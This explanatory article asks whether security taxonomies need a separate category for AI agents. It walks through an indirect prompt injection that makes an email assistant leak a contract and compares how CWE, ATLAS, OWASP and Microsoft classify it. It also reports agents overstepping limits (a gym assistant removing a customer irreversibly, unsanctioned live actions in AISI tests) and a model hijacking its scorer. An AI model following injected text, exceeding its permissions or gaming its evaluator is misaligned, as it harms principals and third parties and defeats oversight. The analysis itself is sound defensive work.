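# Should Security Taxonomies Have a Separate Category for Vulnerable AI Agents?

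## AI agents, security taxonomies and three meanings of "vulnerable"

Security taxonomies are shared lists that sort the ways computer systems fail or are attacked. Developers use them to know which mistakes to look for, and governments and companies use them to count what has gone wrong. Most were developed for ordinary software, whose behaviour a programmer specified in advance. In an AI agent, by contrast, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps, on someone's behalf. An attacker can sometimes manipulate an agent just by putting a paragraph of text where the agent will read it. Some taxonomies now give attacks on agents their own entry or list, while others file them under older headings such as injection or access control. People disagree partly because they use "vulnerable agent" to mean at least three different things.

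### How an agent works

One example of an AI agent is an assistant that can read and send its user's email. The user is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. Every morning, the user asks the assistant to go through new messages and deal with anything routine.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an AI agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software around the model that lets it use tools. The model on its own only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, for example to search a folder or send a file to an address, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

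Six security agencies from five countries give a fuller list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Besides the model and its tools, the list includes external data sources, planning workflows and memory, which stores content that can return to the model's input in later sessions. It also includes privileges, which give the email assistant its power to do damage. The assistant can open a folder of contracts, for example, because somebody, perhaps the user or the employer's IT department, gave it that access.

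The problem starts with the model's input, or prompt, which combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of each incoming email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, which the model may do.

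The same thing can happen to the email assistant. An attacker sends the user a message that looks like a routine query but contains an instruction to forward the latest supplier contract to an outside address. When the assistant fetches the message, the instruction enters the prompt. The model then outputs a request to search the contracts folder, followed by a request to send a file. The scaffolding carries out both because the assistant has permission for both, and the confidential contract leaves the company from the user's own account.

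This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email, so the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. Developers can make these attacks less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize their principal's instructions or by putting markers around outside text. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

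### What a taxonomy sorts

An ordinary software flaw shows how many different things a security list can classify. The web application of MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send files, had a SQL injection flaw, which is a very old kind. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. An application with this flaw builds those commands partly from text that visitors supply, so a visitor can put SQL in the text and get the database to run it.

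Security specialists would call SQL injection a weakness, a type of flaw that can make a system attackable. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the standard public list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The entry for SQL injection, MITRE's *CWE-89*, describes a mistake that could occur in any product with a database behind it. A vulnerability is a particular instance of a weakness in a particular product. The record for MOVEit in the US national database, NIST's *CVE-2023-34362*, gives the affected versions and the consequence, which is that an attacker without a login could get into the product's database. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-89 as the type of flaw. One weakness can have many instances. CyStack's *CWE-89*, a page in a security company's database, gives a count of 2,683 vulnerabilities.

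Other lists classify attack techniques, which are the methods attackers use, regardless of the flaw involved, if any. MITRE keeps one of these lists too, called ATT&CK. *#StopRansomware* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, puts the MOVEit break-ins under the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application". That label would also have fitted if the flaw had been a missing password check. The report includes phishing among the same gang's techniques, and phishing can work by deceiving an employee, without a flaw in any product.

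Risk lists use broader categories. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of the security risks that should most concern developers. OWASP's general Top 10 for 2025 puts SQL injection under "Injection", which ranks fifth, according to CyStack.

Finally, an incident is an event with a date and victims. Starting on 27 May 2023, a criminal gang known as CL0P used the MOVEit flaw to install a hidden control program on customers' servers and steal data from the underlying databases. CISA published its account on 7 June.

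These labels can all be right at once, as they are for the MOVEit affair, which has a weakness number, a vulnerability number, a technique, a risk heading and an incident report. A proposal to add "vulnerable agents" to "the taxonomy" is therefore incomplete until its backers say which list they mean. The new entry would have to describe a mistake developers make if it went in a list of weaknesses, or something attackers do if it went in a list of techniques. In a catalogue of incidents, it would only have to identify a group of events.

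The CWE also contains entries that are not weaknesses. One type is the "category", which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines as a structural item that groups entries with a common characteristic and helps users find them. Most people who argue about a "category" for agents mean something more substantial, a distinct kind of flaw or threat.

David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In both, a system treats an outsider's text as a command, but developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass values to a database so that it never reads them as commands. Language models have no equivalent. He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the email example, the assistant has a right to the contract that the attacker lacks.

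### Susceptible, compromised and rogue agents

Before the attacker's message arrives, the assistant already reads mail from strangers, has access to the contracts and can write to any address. It is a susceptible agent, meaning that an attacker could manipulate it but has not yet done so. A company running an unpatched copy of MOVEit Transfer in April 2023 was in much the same position.

Susceptibility depends more on the whole system than on the model. If the IT department stops the assistant from sending mail outside the company, the contract can't leave by that route, even when the same model reads the same message. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the contracts folder while a stranger's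 email was in its prompt. Such flaws fit what MITRE calls a "composite", in which several weaknesses must be present at once and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

Once the message has arrived and the assistant starts looking for the contract, the assistant is a compromised agent, meaning that it is acting under an attacker's influence. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance compares such an agent to an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and may seem to be working normally. In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

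A compromise can also outlast the message that caused it. If the attacker's email gets the assistant to save a note in its memory, such as "copy all new contracts to this address", the assistant may keep leaking documents after the user deletes the email. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces a separate OWASP list for agents, treats memory poisoning and the hijacking of an agent's goal as distinct risks.

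If a thief steals the assistant's login token and downloads the contract directly, this is ordinary credential theft, because the thief has used the agent's identity but the agent has done nothing. A backdoor planted in the model during training is closer to a true compromise, even though no suspicious email arrives.

A contract can also leave the company from the same account without an attacker. For example, the user asks the assistant to get a better price from a supplier by Friday. The assistant finds a rival supplier's confidential contract with lower prices and forwards it as a bargaining tool. This assistant is a rogue agent, one that acts harmfully outside its task with no attacker involved.

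In 2026, a user's AI assistant booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, according to an Australian Signals Directorate notice (2026) based on an ABC News report. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. The directorate attributed this to specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective as literally stated but in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

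The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious case in July 2026, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs of a single cyber security challenge. Those agents were working on a hacking exercise, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an email assistant would misbehave. But the case shows that an agent can do this kind of harm without an attacker prompting it.

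"Vulnerable" is an odd word for a rogue agent. In the gym case, the security flaw was in the booking system, at least according to the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). That entry, in a monitor of AI incidents, classifies the event as an incident because of the harm to other gym users. The explanation is machine-written, but it shows what qualifies an event for an incident catalogue. A weakness list could record the flaw in the gym's software, but perhaps nothing about the assistant.

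Existing documents draw these lines differently. NIST separates attacks on a model, backdoors in a model, and the risk that an uncompromised model threatens security by pursuing the wrong objective. OWASP's agent list has an entry called "Rogue Agents" that is broader than the term as defined here. The summary of that entry in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* begins "Compromised or misaligned agents". The phrase "Vulnerable AI Agents" comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), where it concerns attacks on agents that represent people or organisations.

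So the case for a new category may be good for one kind of agent and poor for another. For a susceptible agent, which belongs in lists of weaknesses and vulnerabilities, the case depends on whether existing entries already describe what its developers got wrong. A compromised agent is also relevant to lists of attack techniques, and there the case depends on whether the attacker is doing anything those lists lack. A rogue agent has no attacker, so it doesn't belong in a list of attack techniques, although a risk list or an incident catalogue could still include it.

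Specialists can agree that AI agents pose new threats and still disagree about how to classify them. In January 2026, NIST asked the public what security threats were unique to agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents present novel threats, though the question probably attracted people who believed this. Respondents also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting, which is consistent with any of three answers to whether agents need a separate category.

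One answer is that existing categories suffice. The leaked contract would be classified as injection or as an access control failure, and the language model's involvement would be a detail of the case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean this way when they advise organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks, although their advice is about managing risk and doesn't address how to design taxonomies. A second answer is that a new category is needed because the existing ones miss something about the attack or point defenders to the wrong remedy. A third is to add a facet, a separate field that every entry carries alongside its category. The contract would keep its existing category, with "an agent was involved" marked yes, and anyone studying agents could retrieve all the entries with that mark.

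## The category's origin in risk catalogues, and how experts rate it

Hammond and colleagues used the heading "Vulnerable AI Agents" in a report on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, not in a security taxonomy. The report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, describes three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can lead to them. One of the risk factors is multi-agent security, and "Vulnerable AI Agents" is one of six threats under it. A team at MIT later copied the entry into a large database of AI risks, and a panel of experts has since rated the part of the database that contains it.

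### The entry and its neighbours

The central idea of the one-paragraph entry is that an agent is a vulnerable extension of its principal. Someone who can't get into a company's files might get at the assistant that reads them, so each new agent adds to the company's attack surface (the places where an attacker can try to get in). Hammond and colleagues list two general harms. An attacker could extract private information about the principal, or manipulate the agent into doing something the principal wouldn't want. Both harms occur when the email assistant forwards a supplier contract, and that example involves no other AI agent.

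The entry also includes three harms that bear on the safety of AI systems: attacks on overseer agents, which monitor other AI systems; attacks that stop agents from cooperating; and leaks that help agents collude. All three involve at least two AI systems. The leaks are an awkward fit because Hammond and colleagues include accidental ones, which need no attacker.

Their evidence on overseers comes from their own small experiment. They further trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model from Meta, on 120 invented documents, such as newspaper excerpts, that mentioned how prompt injection can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the instructions indicated that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases and received scores of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. When asked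 for the lowest score, it adapted the attack and received −1,000. It never tried this when the instructions indicated a human scorer.

The model had learned how to cheat from the documents, although nobody had told it to, so the 4% is a poor guide to how often AI systems would attack their overseers in practice. The scorer had no tools and did nothing but return a number, so the experiment demonstrates an attack on a model and is only indirect evidence about attacks on agents.

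Most of the neighbouring threats require several agents. In a swarm attack, many weak agents act together, as thousands of hijacked computers can flood a website with traffic. A heterogeneous attack combines agents with different abilities, for example a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. In a cascading security failure, a local compromise spreads through a network like a computer worm. None of these could happen to a company with one agent and no others around it, but that company could still lose its contract to a malicious email.

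This means the entry fits oddly in its group. Hammond and colleagues define multi-agent security as dealing with flaws and attacks that emerge specifically when many AI agents interact. They note that many security settings already involve an attacker and a defender, but their definition is narrower.

The placement can reasonably be defended. The taxonomy also covers risks that are merely much harder to manage with many agents, and an agent that negotiates with strangers' agents all day will probably meet more hostile text than one that only reads its user's mail. The report also warns that its risk factors may overlap. Still, the heading reflects the report's subject more than how the attack works.

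### How the entry reached MIT's database

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) tries to combine the many existing lists of AI risks. The team searched academic databases for documents that met inclusion rules fixed in advance, then checked the works those documents cited, checked later works that cited them, and asked their authors to suggest others. This produced 43 documents, and the team had added 22 more by March 2025. They copied out the risks from each document, with quotations and page numbers. The database's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now reports more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents. Each entry is a risk that somebody has described, so the size of a category measures how much people have written about it, not how often the harm occurs.

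To sort the entries, the team started with the existing classification that seemed to fit best and tried to code every risk with it. When some risks didn't fit, they changed a category or created a new one and tried again. They ended up with seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

The team also labelled every risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. These labels are facets that a user can combine with the domains, for example to find all the intentional privacy risks. But none of them records whether an agent was involved, which is the facet that would matter most here.

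PromptRiskDB's *Vulnerable AI Agents*, a third-party copy of the entry, lists it in subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks". The risk is labelled "intentional" and "post-deployment", which suits an attack on an agent already in use. Its cause is labelled "other", presumably because Hammond and colleagues leave open whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. A copy is weaker evidence than MIT's own spreadsheet, which changes over time, but subdomain 7.6 is the expected place for this risk. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as they were originally presented, without interpretation, and Hammond and colleagues presented this one as part of multi-agent security.

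Subdomain 7.6 may itself have been added because of the same report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates four versions of the database. Version 2 came out in December 2024, before Hammond and colleagues had published, and their report is not among the nine documents added in version 4 a year later, so it must have entered with version 3, in April 2025. The subdomain was probably added at the same time, because its definition reads like a summary of the report. The definition includes conflict and collusion, two of the report's three failure modes. It also lists selection pressures, cascading failures, security flaws, and agents' lack of trust and common information, nearly all of which match headings in the report.

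In the 2025 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues found that multi-agent risks made up 3% of the 1,612 risks then in the database but appeared in only 5% of the 65 documents. That is roughly 50 risks from about three documents, and the report by Hammond and colleagues alone names 33 threats under ten headings. If one report supplied most of the multi-agent subdomain, the subdomain is weak evidence that specialists independently saw a need for it. By comparison, subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", appeared in 37% of the documents, or about 24.

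### Would subdomain 2.2 fit better?

Subdomain 2.2 covers flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware that attackers can exploit. The consequences in its definition are unauthorised access, data and privacy breaches, and "system manipulation causing unsafe outputs or behavior". Subdomain 7.6 covers risks from interactions between agents. The harms in the "Vulnerable AI Agents" entry divide fairly clearly when taken one at a time.

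| Harm in the entry | AI systems needed | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker extracts private information about the principal | One | 2.2, as a privacy breach |
| An attacker makes the agent act against the principal's wishes | One | 2.2, as system manipulation |
| An attacker manipulates an overseer agent | Two | 2.2 for the flaw, 7.6 for the setting |
| An attacker stops agents from cooperating | Two or more | 7.6 |
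| A leak helps agents collude | Two or more | 7.6 |

The two general harms, which are the ones most people would worry about, fit entirely within subdomain 2.2. That makes 2.2 the better choice if the entry can have only one subdomain, though an editor could instead split the entry in two. The case for 7.6 rests mainly on the phrase "new security vulnerabilities" in its definition, which applies only if the vulnerability comes from agents interacting.

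The entry is filed under subdomain 7.6, in domain 7, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Someone who filters the database for subdomain 2.2, or even for all of domain 2, "Privacy & security", will therefore miss it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish security, which prevents harm to a system, from safety, which prevents harm from it. A compromised agent involves both, since the attacker first harms the agent and then uses it to harm the principal, but a scheme that allows one domain per entry can record only one of them.

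### How 272 experts rated the two subdomains

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used MIT's 24 subdomains. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

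Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about; 103 rated 2.2 and 109 rated 7.6. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk.

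Neither subdomain was among the five that experts expected to be most severe if governments and companies carry on as they are. The top five had mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49, so small differences in opinion could have changed their order. The two subdomains were also not among the five most common choices when all the experts picked their three biggest concerns. Still, the experts on average gave every one of the 24 risks, including these two, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

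These percentages may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts were also rating risks in their own fields, which may have especially concerned them.

Despite these problems, the ratings can help a government or a funder decide which risks to work on first. They can't show that 2.2 and 7.6 are different kinds of risk, because the experts were given both categories and had to rate each one. People asked to rate burglary and burglary through a window would probably give two different ratings as well, even though the second is a type of the first.

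Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about how separate the categories are. In a footnote, they say the MIT team put each risk into the most relevant domain "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive". In their supplementary material, however, they describe the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive and give this as a reason for choosing it. They also list as a limitation of the study that some risks overlap even though the taxonomy required distinct labels for them.

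No one rated vulnerable agents separately, either. Subdomain 7.6 also includes collusion between pricing agents and conflict between military ones. An expert could have rated 7.6 high because of military conflict while thinking prompt injection was trivial, or rated it low while thinking prompt injection was serious.

The experts' written comments are more useful on this point. One wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another thought they could be a key mechanism behind the loss of human control over important decisions, a separate subdomain (5.2). In this expert's scenario, society comes to depend on millions of interacting agents and can no longer switch them off to find out what has gone wrong. If multi-agent risk works through other risks in this way, some of the harm counted in its severity rating is also counted in theirs.

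One expert who named both 2.2 and 7.6 as top concerns placed the flaw behind prompt injection under 2.2, which is that models treat an administrator's prompts and a user's alike. Under 7.6, the expert placed the danger of linking several unpredictable models and giving them more permissions, for example in agents that browse the web. The division is sensible, but the attack on the email assistant involves both problems. The attacker exploits the model's confusion about whom to obey as well as the assistant's permissions, and needs only one agent to do it.

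Other experts raised concerns about agents under whichever subdomain they were commenting on. One, commenting on 2.2, listed agents and plugins among the things adding ways to attack AI systems faster than anyone could secure them. Another, commenting on 7.6, wanted infrastructure companies to ensure that sensitive calls to MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data, are authenticated. A single agent with a single tool needs that protection too. A third, commenting on 3.2, which covers polluted information and the loss of a shared reality, described a phone assistant that can act as its owner and is open to prompt injection from scams the owner never sees.

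Saeri and colleagues chose three to five comments per risk as illustrations, so the comments aren't evidence of how common each view was. But these experts raised the vulnerability of agents under at least three different subdomains, even though they had been given the definitions.

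## How current security taxonomies classify attacks on agents

In 2026, MITRE, OWASP, Microsoft and Cisco all revised lists that cover attacks on AI agents. Unlike the MIT database, which collects risks that other people have described, these lists are practical tools for developers, security testers and the people who label newly discovered vulnerabilities. The lists can be compared by how they would classify a single attack, in which a stranger's email gets an AI assistant to forward a confidential contract to an outside address.

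### Weaknesses: the CWE

The CWE has had an entry for prompt injection since November 2024. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" (LLM stands for large language model). The developer's mistake is to build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE treats this as a specific kind of command injection, an older weakness in which a program builds commands from untrusted text.

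That parent entry suggests a remedy. Developers check or clean input to prevent ordinary command injection, and MITRE rates the same measure as highly effective against prompt injection. It works in one of MITRE's examples, where an application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries and an attacker types extra instructions after one of the numbers. The developer can stop this by accepting only text in the form of a CWE number. The email assistant's developer can't do anything similar, because a genuine email can contain almost any text. David C's objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection applies here too.

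It is also unclear whether the email attack belongs in this entry. The definition seems to fit, and MITRE warns in the description about outside sources that an application adds to a prompt. But in a note for people who assign labels, MITRE says that a different entry, which it doesn't name, might be needed when the prompt includes third-party material that the product shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection.

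In practice, the people who label vulnerabilities have improvised. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, includes a flaw in the software platform GitLab that is labelled only CWE-1427. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a work ticket). GCVE's database gives an indirect prompt injection in Eclipse Theia, a code editor, two labels: CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers products that take in functionality from an untrusted source. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro under both CWE-1427 and operating-system command injection, because planted text could let an attacker run commands. The email attack could reasonably be labelled CWE-1427 alone, like the GitLab flaw, or both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, like the Theia flaw.

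CWE-1427 covers only the model's failure to distinguish instructions from other text. The assistant's access to the contracts folder falls under CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". CWE-250 is one of 17 weaknesses in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a "view" (a selection of entries on one subject) that MITRE published in April 2026. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250 and credits OWASP with the term. The CWE therefore classifies an agent with too much access as an instance of a general software weakness.

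None of the 17 is specifically about agents. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists only four as unique to AI: CWE-1427 (flaws in how software prompts a language model), recognition systems that mishandle doctored inputs, failure to check a generative model's output, and badly chosen model settings. The division is untidy, because three of these four also appear in the view's other group, which is supposed to contain weaknesses that are common in software without AI. CWE-1427 can't occur in software that doesn't use a language model.

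In a note attached to the view, the CWE team says it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. The team also thinks the distinction between instructions and data matters less for the CWE than AI researchers tend to assume. The CWE describes insecure behaviour, which can come from code, configuration or data. According to the same note, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

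These counts are for version 4.20. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October, with 16 new weaknesses, so the number specific to AI may have grown. MITRE also renamed its "categories" as "groupings" because people had been confusing them with "classes", which are broad weaknesses in their own right. This change is useful for the debate about whether agents need a "category", because MITRE could add a grouping for agents with little effort and without implying that agents fail in a new way.

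### Attack techniques: ATLAS and NIST

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Both frameworks sort techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage. In ATLAS, the email attack is an instance of "LLM Prompt Injection", under the heading "Execution", according to *Prompt Injection*, a third-party page that maps categories across taxonomies. The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has separate entries for direct and indirect prompt injection, and the email attack belongs under the indirect one.

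The third-party page matches prompt injection with six CWE entries, including command injection, code injection and the failure to check a model's output. Matching it with several entries is reasonable because an attacker who gets text into a prompt can exploit whatever the application does next. The flaw may be code injection if the application runs code that the model writes, or missing output checks if it sends emails that the model drafts. A list of techniques and a list of weaknesses will therefore never correspond one to one, and one list may not need an entry that the other has.

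Classifying an attack by its technique does not depend on the agent's permissions. For example, an attacker might send an email that instructs an assistant to steal files from a contracts folder. If the IT department removes the assistant's access to that folder, the theft fails, but a specialist would still classify the attempt as prompt injection. This kind of classification is therefore of little use to anyone who thinks permissions are the main problem with agents.

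ATLAS includes techniques that are specific to agents. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the year's first update included some contributed by Zenity, a security company. One technique in ATLAS is "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". Nobody could have done this before agents used tools, but attackers have long published malicious software packages in the hope that developers would install them. The technique could be considered new, or an old one with a new target, and the wider dispute over agents is about the same question. ATLAS can list the technique without settling it.

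### OWASP's two lists

OWASP ranks the risks of LLM applications in one list and the risks of agents in another. It published the third edition of the LLM list in early August 2026. The agent list, known as ASI after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, dates from December 2025.

The email attack appears almost word for word in the previous edition of OWASP's LLM list, under *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. In that example, an assistant has mailbox access so that it can summarise incoming messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

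OWASP says the root cause of Excessive Agency is usually one or more of excessive functionality (tools the agent doesn't need), excessive permissions (access it doesn't need) and excessive autonomy (high-impact actions that nobody approves). In OWASP's scenario, the sending function is clearly excessive, but the assistant in the running example needs to send mail to answer routine messages. Whether its access to contracts or its freedom to send them to strangers without asking is excessive depends on the job the user has given it, so identical software could have this flaw at one company and not at another.

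OWASP's definition applies regardless of what causes the model to malfunction, so it also covers an assistant that leaks a rival's contract while negotiating, even if no attacker is involved. OWASP classifies what the developer allowed the assistant to do, which is the same with or without an attacker.

In the 2026 edition, the email attack involves each of the top three entries. The attacker gained control through Prompt Injection (first), the company suffered Sensitive Information Disclosure (second), and Excessive Agency (third) allowed the assistant to disclose the information. As with the MOVEit affair, all three labels can be correct at once.

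The new edition also has a rule for choosing between the two lists. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary that quotes the document at length, the LLM list covers models that are components of an application, while the agent list covers models that are actors, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. By that rule, the email assistant belongs in the agent list. But Excessive Agency, which makes little sense for a model without tools, is still in the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agent list.

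The overlap reflects how the agent list came about. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who lead it, write that OWASP had already covered excessive agency but that they wanted to go deeper into the security of agents. They ended up with ten entries:

- Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01)
- Tool Misuse (ASI02)
- Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03)
- Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04)
- Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05)
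- Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06)
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07)
- Cascading Failures (ASI08)
- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), in which polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions
- Rogue Agents (ASI10)

The email attack most obviously belongs under ASI01, because the attacker's text replaces the assistant's goal. ASI02 also fits, since TechRepublic's summary of it includes agents that misuse legitimate tools because of poisoned inputs, and the assistant's mail tool is legitimate. If the attacker also gets the assistant to save a standing instruction in its memory, ASI06 applies as well. A single email attack can therefore fall under two or three entries, even in a list written only for agents.

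### How incidents entered OWASP's ranking

OWASP had always ranked the LLM list by having practitioners vote on which risks matter most. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project built classifiers to sort the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

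Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP (2026), the project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents, but the rise is believable because more companies now give models tools and permissions, so a model's mistakes can do damage in more ways.

Prompt injection's ranking is more questionable. It stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This "defense effect", as OWASP calls it, may be real, but the incident count would also be low if prompt injection did less harm than practitioners fear.

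Classification could also lower the count of prompt injection cases. A classifier might file an attack like the one on the email assistant under Sensitive Information Disclosure because that was the result, even though prompt injection caused it. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may never appear in them.

The weights don't fully explain the ranking either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both, as Sensitive Information Disclosure apparently did, would score 2 and rank first. So OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as the size of each risk's vote, or the maintainers must have adjusted for the defence effect.

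Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, and it moved from ninth place to seventh. Invicti reports that the maintainers took this gap as a sign that practitioners underestimate how often a model's wrong answer leads to a wrong action. They may be right, but they trusted the incident data here despite discounting it where it ranked a risk low.

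The incident data doesn't bear directly on whether agents need a separate category. It helped OWASP decide how to order its risks, and a large number of incidents under Excessive Agency shows that the heading is useful for sorting, but not that those incidents differ in kind from ordinary cases of software with too many privileges.

### Microsoft's additions

Microsoft's AI red team, a group that finds flaws by attacking systems, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. The taxonomy was largely a forecast, based on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. It separated failures that are unique to agents, such as agent compromise and impersonation, from existing failures that agents make worse. The second group included indirect prompt injection, the method behind the email attack, which the team called "cross-domain prompt injection".

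The second version, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of test attacks on working agent systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces seven new entries and gives four reasons for them. First, open-source agent software had spread faster than security specialists could prepare for. An audit of one such product, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities soon after its launch. Second, MCP had become the standard way to connect agents to tools, and MCP software accounted for 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into commercial use. The fourth reason was the twelve months of testing.

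The updated taxonomy gives screen-operating agents their own entry, "Computer Use Agent Visual Attack". An attacker can hide instructions in text too small for a person to read, in buttons outside the visible part of the page, or in an image. Microsoft says the original taxonomy had no dedicated coverage of these agents and that experience showed it was needed.

OWASP widened its existing Prompt Injection category, rather than adding a new one, to cover instructions hidden in images, audio and video. The attack works in much the same way whether the model reads an email or a screenshot, which supports OWASP's choice. But a defender who filters the text of incoming mail won't catch an instruction inside a picture, and a tester with no separate item for screenshots might forget to test them. Microsoft, which wrote its taxonomy partly for testers, made seven additions and tells testers to treat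 them all as mandatory.

Microsoft also added "Goal Hijacking" because it found that its existing entry on agent compromise didn't sufficiently distinguish how an attacker gets control from what the attacker wants the agent to do. In goal hijacking, instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal without fully compromising the agent. The email attack could be classified as goal hijacking, cross-domain prompt injection, or both.

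The other five additions are:

- compromised plugins and tool descriptions in an agent's supply chain
- false claims of identity or authority between agents
- material planted early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of how the agent works

Microsoft compares false claims between agents to the confused deputy, an older security problem, except that here natural language causes the confusion.

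The testing supports some entries better than others. The most consistently successful attack was getting past human approval, for example by sending so many requests that the reviewer stopped reading them. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way to gain access. Some attacks went from an outside message to stolen data with no human involvement after the agent had started. But the announcement gives frequencies in words, such as "very high", rather than numbers. Red teams also choose what to try, so the results are a poor guide to what criminals do. Microsoft says the year's findings falsified some predictions, but it doesn't say which ones or mention removing any entries as a result.

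### Cisco's merger and its rule about outside instructions

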